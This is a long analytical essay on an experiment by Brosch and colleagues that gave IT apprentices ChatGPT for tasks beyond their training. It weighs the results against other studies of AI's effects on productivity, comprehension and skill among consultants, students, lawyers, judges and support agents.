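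None of the four checks draws on working engineers, although other teams did ask practitioners about their tasks. Wiles and colleagues had data scientists at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) develop the tasks, and chose ones for which the firm would normally bring in a data scientist. For another BCG experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues surveyed 11 of the firm's managing directors and partners, who confirmed that the tasks drew on skills the firm looks for. A similar panel of engineering managers could say whether they would give the apprentices' tasks to a new engineer, and whether they already give them to technicians. It is fairly safe to say that the tasks go beyond the apprentices' formal training. It is plausible that they used to require an engineer, but that depends more on how well the researchers modelled an engineer's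 work.

### Is a higher score the same as success?

Brosch and colleagues ask which tasks apprentices can "successfully perform", but they find that AI helps apprentices perform "more successfully". An apprentice whose score rises from 20% to 50% has performed more successfully, but may still produce work that an employer can't use.

One way to make the stronger claim precise is to choose a pass mark *c*, the lowest score at which the work is good enough to use. A task then belongs to a worker's task set if:

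score on the task ≥ *c*

Task expansion means that more apprentices reach *c* with AI than without it. An average doesn't tell us how many do. Suppose that apprentices with AI average 67%, which is about what a doubling implies across the three tasks. If the pass mark is 50%, the share who pass could be as low as:

(67 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 34%

If the average score is 67% and the pass mark is 50%, the share of apprentices who pass could be anything from about 34% to 100%. It is about 34% if those who pass get full marks and the rest fall just short of 50%, and 100% if everyone scores 67%. If the pass mark is 80%, the share could be anything from zero to 84% (67/80).

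Choosing the pass mark is the hard part. Examiners could set one for the within-curriculum task, but for the migration plan, someone who runs such projects would have to decide which mistakes make a plan unusable. An apprentice who leaves a data backup out of the plan may lose only a few points out of 100, even though the customer could lose all its data as a result.

A comparison with working engineers avoids some of these decisions. If engineers do the same tasks under the same conditions, researchers can calculate how much of the gap AI closes:

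share of gap closed = (score with AI − score without AI) / (engineers' score − score without AI)

Suppose AI raises apprentices' average score from 30% to 60%. If engineers working without AI average 90%, AI has closed half the gap. If they average only 65% in 20 minutes, it has closed 86% of the gap, and apprentices with AI score nearly as well as the engineers.

None of the four main findings that Brosch and colleagues list gives a pass rate or compares apprentices with engineers. Their registered plan, *New Technologies and Productivity*, includes only an AI group and a control group. Their evidence supports the claim that apprentices do much better on advanced tasks, but it does not yet show that apprentices can now do those tasks.

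### Consultants doing data science

Wiles and colleagues did have an expert benchmark, which makes their experiment the most useful comparison. An earlier version of their paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, has most of the details. They ran the experiment in March and April 2024 and gave GPT-4 to the consultants in the AI group. Of the 986 consultants they recruited, 573 began and 487 finished both of their tasks. The dropout rate didn't differ significantly between the groups. For the benchmark, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI.

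Each consultant got two of three tasks. The coding task was to clean and combine two datasets in Python and find the five customers with the highest average. The statistics task included finding errors in an analysis plan of the kind AI might produce. In the prediction task, consultants used past football results to work out how predictable each match was.

| Task | Points below data scientists, without ChatGPT | Points below data scientists, with ChatGPT | Share of gap closed |
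|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 78% |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 62% |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 40% |

The prediction row measures how far a consultant's answer was from the closest answer by a data scientist, so some of the difference may only reflect a different but reasonable method. Still, consultants using ChatGPT closed much of the gap with data scientists on all three tasks, though they didn't fully close it on any.

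People have interpreted these numbers differently. In the earlier version of their paper, Wiles and colleagues wrote that consultants with ChatGPT came close to the data scientists on two of the three tasks. The BCG Henderson Institute, the consultancy's think tank, concluded that such workers come close enough to experts to do tasks they couldn't do before. In the newest version, Wiles and colleagues instead stress that they can reject the idea that the consultants did as well as the data scientists.

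In coding, the consultants with ChatGPT were 14 points behind the data scientists, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30 points behind to 2 points ahead. Because that interval includes zero, the earlier version took the more hopeful reading that the consultants did just as well. But the interval also includes a gap of 30 points. The small group of experts makes the benchmark imprecise, so even a real gap could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

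The coding task also shows that the average score can rise even when almost nobody gets the right answer. The answer was a list of five customers, which took ten correct steps to reach. Of the 167 consultants with ChatGPT who submitted something, five (3%) got it right, and nobody in the control group did. Wiles and colleagues had planned to use the correct answer as their outcome, but with so few successes they switched to counting correct steps. On that measure, ChatGPT closed 78% of the gap.

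That may be too harsh, since the consultants had 90 minutes, while someone at work could often take longer or ask a colleague. It would also help to know how many of the data scientists got the answer right. But the same thing could have happened with the apprentices, who had only 20 minutes and whose scores are also shares of the available points.

After the tasks, all the consultants answered five questions on related topics, such as how to filter rows in Python, without ChatGPT. The group that had used ChatGPT did no better overall than the control group. Wiles and colleagues therefore compare AI to an exoskeleton, which lets people lift more only while they wear it. Five questions are a crude test of learning, but the result supports a narrower definition of task expansion, in which workers can do the new task only while the tool is available.

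Using ChatGPT also made the consultants worse at judging what it could do. Afterwards, they estimated how likely GPT-4 was to answer various questions correctly. On all four questions that it couldn't answer, the consultants who had used it gave estimates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group's. This is a particular problem when people use AI for tasks outside their own field, because they have to rely mostly on their sense of what it can do when deciding whether to trust an answer.

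### Who did the work?

An apprentice could earn 70 points for a migration plan by pasting the task into ChatGPT, copying the reply and handing it in after three minutes. She could also earn 70 points by asking ChatGPT for a plan, noticing that it moves the customer database before anyone has made a backup, and getting ChatGPT to correct the order. The treatment effect would be the same in both cases, but she would have used her knowledge of IT only in the second.

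A score for ChatGPT working alone would show how much the apprentices add:

apprentice's contribution = score with AI − score of AI alone

Suppose apprentices average 30 points without AI and 60 with it. If ChatGPT alone scores 40, the apprentices add 20 points to its score. If it scores 60, they add nothing on average. If it scores 75, they would have done better to copy its answer, and some of them probably ignored it, changed correct parts or ran out of time.

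The researchers would need to use the same models the apprentices used and run each task several times, because ChatGPT's answers vary. Even then, a contribution of zero would be ambiguous, because an apprentice who carefully checks a good answer and leaves it unchanged submits the same work as one who never reads it.

The chat logs could help researchers tell whether apprentices were supervising ChatGPT. They can check whether an apprentice ever challenged a reply, compare the replies with the submitted answer, and use the timestamps to see how long the apprentice spent between the two. The most informative cases are those where ChatGPT made a mistake, because apprentices who were supervising it would have corrected most of its mistakes instead of copying them into their answers.

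*How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) combines both methods. Its researchers had GPT models solve all the exercises from a large introductory programming course. They also gave students a chatbot for a coding exercise and labelled what the students asked it. Brosch and colleagues have the material to do something similar, and their project page lists how apprentices interact with AI among their research questions. However, their four main findings don't cover these interactions or include a score for ChatGPT alone.

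Wiles and colleagues chose tasks that ChatGPT could not solve on its own, so a fully correct answer required some human input. Partial credit may still reflect ChatGPT's work rather than the apprentice's, because ChatGPT could get several steps right even when its final answer was wrong.

Their results do suggest that scores depended partly on the person using ChatGPT. Among consultants with ChatGPT, those who were already competent coders scored about 11 points higher on the coding task than those who had never coded, 8 points higher on statistics and 14 points higher on prediction. If everyone had copied the same answers, these differences should have been close to zero. But in the self-study experiment by Anand and Idan, people's competence at interacting with AI predicted who gained most from a language model, while their grades and prior knowledge did not. The user's contribution may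 therefore be skill with the tool more than knowledge of the subject.

An employer with a good migration plan may not care whether the apprentice or ChatGPT wrote it, just as we say a crane operator can lift steel beams even though the crane does the lifting. But operating a crane takes training. If ChatGPT's own answer is as good as the apprentice's, anyone who can copy and paste can now do the same tasks, and the apprenticeship has nothing to do with it. One could test this by giving the tasks and ChatGPT to apprentice hairdressers. If they did as well as the IT apprentices, the experiment would have measured little besides what ChatGPT can do.

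### Tasks on which AI does harm

The answer also depends on which tasks the researchers chose. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 BCG consultants realistic consulting tasks, with or without GPT-4. About half were asked to develop a new shoe in 18 steps, from first ideas to a press release. Those in this group who had GPT-4 completed 12% more steps, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 30% higher.

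The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this task to be about as complex as the shoe task, but to lead GPT-4 to the wrong answer. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary, but the interview notes held details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% with AI and 60% of those who had also received instruction on writing prompts.

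Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this boundary a "jagged frontier" because tasks that look equally hard to people can fall on either side of it. Their experiment shows how much an average gain depends on which tasks are selected, but not how common tasks beyond the frontier are, since it included only one, chosen for that reason. The apprentices' experiment had four advanced tasks, two for each branch. If one of them had been like the brand task, the average gain could have been much smaller, or even negative for that branch. The apprentices' experiment is therefore evidence of expansion into these particular tasks, but provides little evidence of how much of an engineer's job apprentices could take on.

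The consultants also made these mistakes in a field they knew. Apprentices working outside their training would presumably find it harder to notice when ChatGPT had missed something.

AI can also raise scores by making wrong answers more convincing. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, graders who did not know the right brand rated how coherent and persuasive each consultant's recommendation was. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.3 out of 10, and AI raised this by 1.4 to 1.8 points. The apprentices' scores could have the same bias if markers gave points for steps that merely sounded sensible. The risk is smaller for a forecasting algorithm, which someone can test on real data, than for a written migration plan, which nobody can run and whose score therefore depends much more on the marking scheme and on who applied it.

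### How far from one's own field?

A software developer who takes on a software engineer's task is doing work close to their own. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AI becomes less helpful as the distance between two occupations grows. It reports an experiment with 78 employees at a large British firm, which Outsource Accelerator's *AI helps employees learn faster but hits an 'expertise wall'* identifies as IG Group.

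According to Fortune (2026), the task was to plan and then write an article for the company's website. Web analysts did this regularly. Marketing specialists had related jobs but didn't usually write such articles, and the data scientists and software developers had unrelated jobs. Only some people in each group had access to AI.

With AI, all three groups planned their articles about equally well. When writing them, the marketing specialists nearly matched the web analysts, but the technology specialists were 13% behind their colleagues, according to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*. The researchers call this the "GenAI wall", meaning that AI can enable people to work in a field close to their own but not in a distant one.

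This is a small study to base a general rule on. If the 78 employees were spread evenly over three occupations, with and without AI, there were 13 people in each group. A comparison between two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more, which is five times the smallest difference that the apprentices' experiment could reliably detect. It's also a little surprising that AI stopped helping when the task was writing a web article, since language models are good at that.

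Still, the pattern fits the results for consultants who could already code. With ChatGPT, they came within 5 points of the data scientists on both coding and statistics. If already knowing a related field helps, IT apprentices are well placed, because they share tools and vocabulary with engineers even if they have never planned a migration. That makes it more likely that their gains reflect real ability to use AI on the new tasks, but less likely that workers from unrelated occupations would gain as much.

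### Stronger models since autumn 2025

The experiments with consultants used GPT-4, while the apprentices' plan listed GPT-4o and GPT-5. The difference is large for software work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports that AI systems could solve 4.4% of the problems on SWE-Bench, a standard test of software engineering, in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. It also cites a 2025 benchmark of economically valuable tasks on which AI matched or beat up to 47% of industry professionals.

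AI models have improved a lot since the apprentices used them, particularly at doing software work on their own, so workers can now realistically hand over a whole task. Brosch and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who fully delegated coding tasks to AI became more productive but learned less.

Better models change how we should interpret all these experiments. A current model could probably do the tasks that Wiles and colleagues designed to be too hard for GPT-4, such as cleaning and merging two datasets. The remaining gap between consultants and data scientists should therefore be smaller today, and AI should mislead people on fewer tasks. If Brosch and colleagues repeated their experiment now, apprentices with AI would probably score higher, and more of them would reach any given score.

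But a better model would also score higher without an apprentice, so a high score would be weaker evidence about the person using it. Suppose apprentices with AI scored 65 in 2025, when ChatGPT alone would have scored 50, and that today the scores would be 92 and 90. The treatment effect would be 27 points larger, but the apprentices' own contribution would have fallen from 15 points to 2.

The experiment's tasks are fully written out, as exam problems are. A technician planning a real migration has to find out which programs the customer still uses, which of them can be offline on a weekday, and what other requirements nobody has mentioned. ChatGPT can't do much with that information until someone has gathered it. An apprentice who can gather it may contribute a lot even when the model writes the whole plan, but a 20-minute task that supplies all the facts gives them little chance to show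 that skill.

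## Did apprentices understand the work they handed in?

An apprentice who hands in a good migration plan copied from ChatGPT may not be able to explain it to a customer. Brosch and colleagues had apprentices answer four questions about the underlying material without AI straight after each task, and used the answers to calculate a comprehension score.

They found no evidence that AI lowered comprehension on any task. On several tasks, apprentices who had used ChatGPT understood the material better than those who hadn't. This is unlikely to be luck, assuming these gains were statistically significant. If AI had no effect, each of the six tasks would still have a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain, but the chance of two or more doing so would be only about 1%. (That treats the six results as independent, which is only roughly right because each apprentice did three of the tasks.)

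The comparison sets a low bar, however. Suppose apprentices without AI hand in a third of a decent migration plan, apprentices with ChatGPT hand in two thirds, and both groups answer two of the four questions correctly. The AI group understands as much as the control group, but its work goes further beyond what it understands. An employer deciding whether to trust these apprentices with a migration would want to know how many questions they got right, as well as how they compared with the control group.

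The questions also had to suit both groups, so they almost certainly weren't about what an individual apprentice had written. An apprentice may know why companies back up their data before a migration without knowing why her own plan moves the payroll system last. Someone would have to ask her to defend the plan to find out whether she understands it.

### How large a loss could the questions have missed?

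BIBB words the result carefully, as no "statistically significant" worsening, which is weaker than no worsening because it leaves room for a small loss. A confidence interval would show how large that loss could be. The usual 95% interval is:

confidence interval = estimate ± 1.96 × standard error

The standard error here is about √(2/*n*) standard deviations, where *n* is the number of people in each group, as in the calculation of the smallest detectable effect. Each main task went to only one branch, so if the branches were the same size, about 168 apprentices per group did each task. That gives a standard error of 0.11 standard deviations and an interval extending 0.21 on either side of the estimate. Even if the estimated effect on a task were exactly zero, the true effect could plausibly be a loss or gain of up to 0.21 standard deviations.

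That is a modest loss. If apprentices have an even chance on each question and the questions are unrelated, the standard deviation is exactly one question, so a loss of 0.21 means that about one apprentice in five gets one more question wrong. But school students lost slightly less, 0.19 standard deviations, in the best-known experiment on AI and learning, described below, so a zero estimate on a single task couldn't rule out a loss as large as theirs. Combining the two branches would narrow the interval to about 0.15 on either side, and a zero estimate could then rule out that loss. Adjusting for how well apprentices understood the baseline task, which also had comprehension questions, would narrow the interval further.

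Four questions are also a short test, and luck plays a large part in short tests. Measured in standard deviations, this shrinks any effect:

observed effect = true effect × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in understanding. If reliability is 0.5, a true loss of 0.30 standard deviations will appear as a loss of 0.21.

To claim that AI does no harm, researchers can decide beforehand on the largest loss they would consider unimportant, then check that the confidence interval rules out a larger one. If they chose 0.1 standard deviations and the estimate came out at zero, they would need about 770 apprentices per group on the same task. This check is unnecessary for the tasks on which AI significantly improved comprehension, because the whole interval is above zero.

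### Understanding, remembering and doing

Understanding a task just after finishing it is different from remembering it later or being able to do the next one alone. For example, an apprentice who has just read ChatGPT's program for forecasting what customers will buy may be able to explain why it checks its forecasts against purchases that weren't used to build it. Three weeks later, she may have forgotten. Writing such a program from an empty file is a separate skill that involves choosing a method, making mistakes and finding them, and she may not have done any of this.

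Brosch and colleagues measured only what their abstract calls "immediate" comprehension. They could not have measured skill, because the AI group had ChatGPT for all three main tasks. A final task without ChatGPT for anyone would have shown whether an hour of working with it made apprentices better or worse at working on their own.

Understanding may well hold up while skill suffers. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's senior professionals became experts by working through cases unaided, getting them wrong and being corrected. If that is how people build expertise, an apprentice who reads good answers all day may understand each one without getting that practice. Wiles and colleagues, for instance, found that consultants did far better at data science with ChatGPT but answered technical questions no better once they lost access to it.

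### Why might AI have helped?

The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT usually gives reasons along with the steps when someone asks it for a migration plan, and the person may remember them long enough to answer four questions. Researchers could test this by checking the chat logs to see whether the answer to each question appeared in the replies an apprentice received. If the gains from AI are concentrated on the questions whose answers appeared, the explanations probably caused them. This would be more convincing than comparing apprentices who asked for explanations with those who didn't, because the ones who asked may be more curious.

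Another explanation is that many apprentices without AI gave up on the hardest tasks and so learned little from them. In that case, AI should improve comprehension most on the tasks that the control group most often left blank, and the recorded times should show them stopping early. With only six tasks, this pattern would be suggestive at best. It could also appear if ChatGPT's explanations are most useful on hard tasks.

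The frustration that may have lowered scores on later tasks could also have led apprentices without AI to click through the questions without thinking. *New Technologies and Productivity* planned possible further analyses of apprentices' effort and their confidence in their results. Data on effort would help show whether they clicked through, and data on confidence would show whether apprentices with ChatGPT understood as much as they thought they did.

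The control group had no internet access. If the questions were about concepts that an apprentice could look up in two minutes, a browser might have improved comprehension as much as ChatGPT did.

### Undergraduates with and without ChatGPT

An experiment with American undergraduates comes closer to isolating the effect of AI, because the control group could search the web. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write a short essay on it. One group could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open. The other group could use Google, Wikipedia and the college library, but not AI. Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, they took a ten-question test and wrote a second essay, also without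 help.

Students without AI scored 56.3% on the first test, and access to AI added 6.7 percentage points, or 0.27 standard deviations. A week later the gain was 5.1 points, about three quarters of the original. The reported p-value of 0.034 implies a confidence interval for the first gain from about 0.02 to 0.5 standard deviations, so AI probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Students with AI were also 12.6 points more likely to break the rules on the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that rule-breaking accounts for at most about a third of the gain.

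The students worked just as long with AI, but they spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. The apprentices may have done something similar, leaving the drafting to ChatGPT and spending most of their time reading.

Having AI barely changed the quality of students' first essays. On a second essay a week later, written without AI, those who had used it earlier scored 0.30 standard deviations higher on clarity and 0.26 higher on keeping to the question. This is better evidence of lasting skill than a multiple-choice test, though the gain in overall quality was not statistically significant.

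Contractor and Reyes also sorted the AI users by their chat logs. About half mostly had the AI explain things, and about a third mostly had it do the work.

| Effect of AI, in standard deviations | Used AI to explain | Used AI to do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Test, same day | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Test, one week later | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Essay quality, with AI | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Essay quality, one week later without AI | 0.22 | 0.02 |

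The essay results fit the common-sense view that people don't learn to write by having something else write for them. But the students chose how to use AI, so the two kinds of user may already have differed in motivation. The groups were also small, and neither of the explanation group's gains a week later was statistically significant at the 5% level. The explanation group's lead on the later test, 0.29 against 0.19, could easily be due to chance.

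Even the favourable overall result may not carry over to ordinary work. Contractor and Reyes note that they measured learning per unit of time, and that many students use AI to spend less time on a task. The apprentices had 20 minutes set aside for each task, but a technician who has a usable plan after two minutes can move on to the next job.

### School mathematics and a new programming library

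The clearest warning comes from a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in Turkish high-school mathematics classes. Some students practised with ordinary GPT-4, which would give them solutions, and others used a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead. According to Contractor and Reyes, students with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on a later exam taken without it. Brosch and colleagues describe AI used in this way as a "crutch".

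Students do practice problems to learn how to solve problems, so getting the solutions from GPT-4 defeats the purpose. But the apprentices had not been taught the beyond-curriculum material, and those who couldn't start the task on their own got little practice with or without AI.

Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found an average learning gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses tended to occur where AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains where it acted more like a coach. Gallegos similarly concluded from a field experiment at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez that learning gains came more from guiding how students used AI than from adopting it. So the Turkish result is not typical, but it is to be expected when people can skip the practice.

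Software engineers are more like the apprentices than school students are. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 engineers learned a new Python library, a collection of ready-made code that programmers build on. Those with an AI assistant scored 17% lower on questions about understanding and debugging the code, and they weren't significantly more productive. The AI group included the engineers mentioned earlier, who delegated all their coding and gained productivity but learned less.

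With about 26 people in each group, chance alone could move the result by roughly half a standard deviation in either direction, so the size of the loss is very uncertain. The patterns among engineers who used AI in different ways are even more uncertain. But this experiment conflicts most directly with the apprentices' result, because it also tested people in software soon after they had worked with AI.

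### Patent lawyers after three months

An hour with ChatGPT can't show how daily use affects people. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, followed patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Park (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean summary of the paper, reports that 90 lawyers got an unreleased AI writing tool from Google and 43 worked without it. At the end, all of them had to correct a patent application full of errors without using AI. The application was AI-generated, so the task was similar to what technicians do when they check a plan that ChatGPT has written.

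Lawyers wrote better drafts with the tool, by 0.34 standard deviations after about 10 days and 0.38 after about 90. Junior lawyers (those with less than seven years' experience) improved more than senior ones. On the correction task without AI, however, senior lawyers who had used the tool did 0.45 standard deviations better than senior lawyers who hadn't, while juniors showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* adds that the juniors' scores split, with more strong results and more weak ones.

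Autor told Fortune that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' tackles Gen Z's AI paradox*). He thinks only people who already had a good mental model of the work could use AI to improve their own skills. If so, that would be bad for apprentices, who have less experience than almost any of these lawyers.

However, the result for juniors rests on very few people. Park notes that only 24 of them did the correction task, 7 of whom were in the control group. The standard error of the difference is then about:

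√(1/17 + 1/7) = 0.45 standard deviations

The confidence interval extends 0.88 on either side of the juniors' average gain of zero, so the true effect could be a gain as large as the seniors' 0.45 or a serious loss. Adjusting for lawyers' characteristics might narrow the interval, but it would have to shrink by about half to show that juniors gained less than 0.45. The reported split is also tentative, because seven people are too few to show how widely juniors' scores normally vary.

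About a third of the lawyers dropped out before the correction task, though at nearly the same rate in both groups. Under the plan in Autor (2025), *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, lawyers would correct drafts at the start and again three months later, but Park lists this task only at the end. An earlier score for each lawyer would have made the comparison among juniors much more precise. Google supplied the tool, paid for the study and employed Autor's six co-authors. However, the lawyers who graded the work came from an independent firm and didn't know who had used AI.

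### Support agents during outages

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer-support agents who worked with an AI assistant, and used the assistant's outages to find out what the agents had learned. Brosch and colleagues report that the agents kept their productivity gains during the outages. If the agents had merely been passing on the assistant's advice, their performance should have dropped back to its old level.

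The outages tested agents' skill on the job, and neither the apprentices nor the undergraduates took such a test. Outages are also hard to predict, so agents couldn't prepare for them. But agents improve with experience anyway, so any interpretation of the result has to separate that improvement from what the AI taught them. In the abstract of an earlier version, which appears in Innovation Growth Lab's *Submit trial*, the three economists wrote only that AI "may lead to worker learning". They suggested that the software passed the best agents' methods on to newer ones.

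### Why do the studies disagree?

| People | Prior expertise | Use of AI | Test without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT apprentices | Trained for one task in three | Unrestricted ChatGPT | Straight after each task | No evidence of a loss, gains on several tasks |
| Turkish school students | Still learning the subject | GPT-4 that gave solutions | Later exam | 0.19 SD lower |
| Software engineers | Professionals new to the library | AI assistant, which some left to do all the coding | After the coding | 17% lower |
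| Undergraduates | Little knowledge of the topic | Any AI tool, as they liked | Same day and a week later | 0.27 SD higher both times |
| Junior patent lawyers | Under seven years | Writing tool for three months | End of the three months | No average gain |
| Senior patent lawyers | Seven years or more | Writing tool for three months | End of the three months | 0.45 SD higher |
| Support agents | New and experienced | Assistant in daily work | During outages | Kept their gains |

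(SD stands for standard deviations.)

The delay before the test doesn't explain the disagreement. The engineers who used AI did worse soon after their task, while the undergraduates who used it were still ahead a week later, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the benefit faded with time. Contractor and Reyes mention two other experiments that measured retention, one of them with a coding test after a week, and both found gains of 0.41 standard deviations.

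Prior expertise doesn't explain the differences in results either. The result for patent lawyers fits that explanation, if the figure for juniors is reliable. But the engineers did worse even though they were professionals, and undergraduates who knew almost nothing about their topics did better.

The apprentices, the undergraduates and the Turkish students with ordinary GPT-4 could all ask for complete answers, so how freely people could use AI matters less than one might think. How they used it could matter a great deal. This is the most popular explanation, and the undergraduates' essays support it, but people chose for themselves how to use AI. To show that the way people use AI is the cause, researchers would have to randomly assign some apprentices to ask only for explanations.

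The studies also differ in what their control groups did, though this gets less attention. Turkish students without AI practised mathematics, and engineers without AI had to work through the new library themselves, so both groups learned something. Many apprentices without AI, however, had nothing to work from and handed in nothing. AI would then look harmful when it replaces useful practice and helpful when the alternative is being stuck. This could explain why the apprentices' result differs from the engineers', though not why the undergraduates did better than classmates who could search the web.

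The tests also measured different things. The apprentices and undergraduates answered questions about facts and ideas, which people can learn from a good explanation, whereas solving equations and finding bugs are skills that people mostly learn through practice. If so, ChatGPT could have helped the apprentices understand cloud migration better without making them any better at planning one. This explanation is plausible but remains a guess, because it fits less well with the coding test after a week and the support agents, where people got better at the work itself.

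The apprentices also had newer models than the Turkish students' GPT-4, whose explanations are probably better. Workers who now hand whole tasks to AI have less to read, correct or puzzle over. Nobody has yet tested whether apprentices who work this way could answer four questions about the task afterwards.

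## Which apprentices gained most?

Apprentices who rated their AI skills highly generally gained more from ChatGPT than their classmates, while schooling before the apprenticeship made no consistent difference. Brosch and colleagues had registered both comparisons in advance, so they didn't pick them after seeing the results. Their plan, *New Technologies and Productivity*, also listed a comparison by ability, which the team could measure with the baseline task, but none of the paper's four main findings is about whether weaker apprentices gained more.

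### Skill at using AI

The team compared the gains of apprentices above and below the median for self-reported AI literacy. According to BIBB, some questions covered whether apprentices could write helpful requests, spot mistakes in AI's answers and use AI for their own goals in learning and at work. Others covered how well they understood the technology. The difference in gains between the two groups came mainly from the questions about using AI.

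The more literate half's larger gain could come from higher scores with AI or from lower scores without it. Suppose apprentices above the median average 70 points with ChatGPT, those below it average 60, and both average 35 without it. The more literate half then gains 10 points more because it uses ChatGPT better. The difference would also be 10 points if both halves averaged 65 with ChatGPT, but the more literate half averaged 25 without it and the other half 35. That could happen if keen users of AI have had less practice at working without it. The control group's average score for each half would show where the difference comes from.

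The registered plan also doesn't specify whether apprentices rated themselves before or after the tasks. If they did so afterwards, an apprentice who had just produced a good plan with ChatGPT might have rated her skills higher than she would have beforehand. The more literate half of the AI group would then include extra people who had done well, which would exaggerate the link between literacy and gains.

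Even if apprentices had rated their AI literacy before the tasks, the ratings wouldn't prove that teaching it raises gains. The experiment randomly assigned access to ChatGPT, but not skill at using it. Apprentices who rate themselves highly may be more motivated or better at IT, and a lesson on writing prompts wouldn't give their classmates either advantage. The schooling result is slight evidence against the possibility that AI literacy is only a stand-in for academic ability. If it were, apprentices with higher school-leaving certificates should have gained more too.

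In Anand and Idan's self-study experiment, people who were better at working with AI also gained more. This finding has the same weakness, because the experiment didn't randomly assign competence with AI. Anand and Idan had 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, study language models for at least three hours a day over three days. Students who used ChatGPT averaged 56% on the final test, against 48% for those who used other resources. Anand and Idan also describe their measure of competence with AI inconsistently, listing it among the students' self-assessments but later writing that they inferred it from behaviour.

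Anand and Idan randomly gave some of the beginners with ChatGPT an outline of what to study and in what order. Those students averaged 45%, compared with 38% for beginners with ChatGPT alone, and the outline seemed to help most where competence with AI was low. Both results fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. They recommend short training in using AI, but they didn't test any.

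### Experiments with training

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) did test it, in *Courts of Tomorrow*, with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. Brosch and colleagues cite the judges experiment as consistent with the pattern among apprentices. One group got JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches Pakistani judgments and statutes, and six 90-minute lectures on how to use it. A second group got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and a control group got only the general course.

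Judges who had learned to use the tool logged in about 56 times on average, compared with about 10 for those who had access to it but took the general course. They also used it differently, more often to improve or summarise text and less often for open legal questions, where answers are hard to check.

It is less clear that the lectures made judges more productive. Courts resolved more cases in districts where more judges had both JudgeGPT and the lectures. The increase was 6.3% in a district with the median share of such judges, about 20%. But this compares having both with having neither. The judges with JudgeGPT and the general course didn't start until February 2025, after the court records end, so we can't tell from those records what the lectures added. The increase is also surprisingly large. If it came entirely from the judges with JudgeGPT, each of them would have resolved about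 32% more cases with a tool they opened once or twice a week.

Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, measured the effect of training on performance more directly. They gave 164 law students an exam on spotting the legal issues in a case. Some had no AI, some could use a language model, and some could use it and also got about ten minutes of training. The training raised the share of students who used the model from 26% to 41%. It also raised grades by 0.27 points, about a third of a letter grade, compared with access alone. Access without training didn't improve grades. The training seems to have raised grades mostly by getting more students to use the model, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

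This makes the result less relevant to the apprentices, most of whom already use AI. Only about a quarter of the judges were familiar with language models beforehand, and about three quarters of the law students who had access without training did not use the model. IT apprentices would need training that helps existing users use AI better, and there is less evidence that this works.

Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing it. They gave 388 employees of a large retailer the same AI tool and varied only the guidance. Employees who had to follow a set procedure for using AI in pairs wrote far fewer documents, and worse ones, than those who could use it as they liked. Training people to treat AI as a thought partner was associated with better documents, but only at the top of the quality range. Bad guidance can therefore be worse than none, and good guidance may mostly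 help people who are already strong.

People may also learn to write requests without learning to check the results. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, followed 87 university educators who took an online course on AI and built 214 chatbots. The educators used the parts of prompts they had templates for, but rarely tried strategies without one. They tested their chatbots on routine questions and seldom revised them, and their tests missed 74% of the ways users later tried to misuse or trip up the chatbots. An apprentice with a template for requests might get a tidy migration plan from ChatGPT and never ask what happens if the transfer fails halfway.

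Apprentices who were more skilled at using AI tended to gain more, so a course could raise their overall score on an AI literacy questionnaire without improving the part that seems to matter. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), which is about persuasion and not work, reports that a role-playing exercise raised people's AI literacy scores by 0.63 points for understanding AI's concepts but by only 0.27 for applying AI.

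### Why didn't schooling matter?

Early experiments suggested that AI helps the weakest workers most. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang had 453 professionals with university degrees do two writing tasks each in early 2023, and gave half of them ChatGPT for the second. Without ChatGPT, the correlation between a person's two grades was 0.41, so good writers tended to stay ahead. With it, the correlation was only 0.14, because people with low first grades improved the most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond also found the largest gains among novice support agents.

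Noy and Zhang also found a likely reason for this. Most people submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing, so their own writing ability mattered less. Their grades were no higher than the grades ChatGPT's unedited text received.

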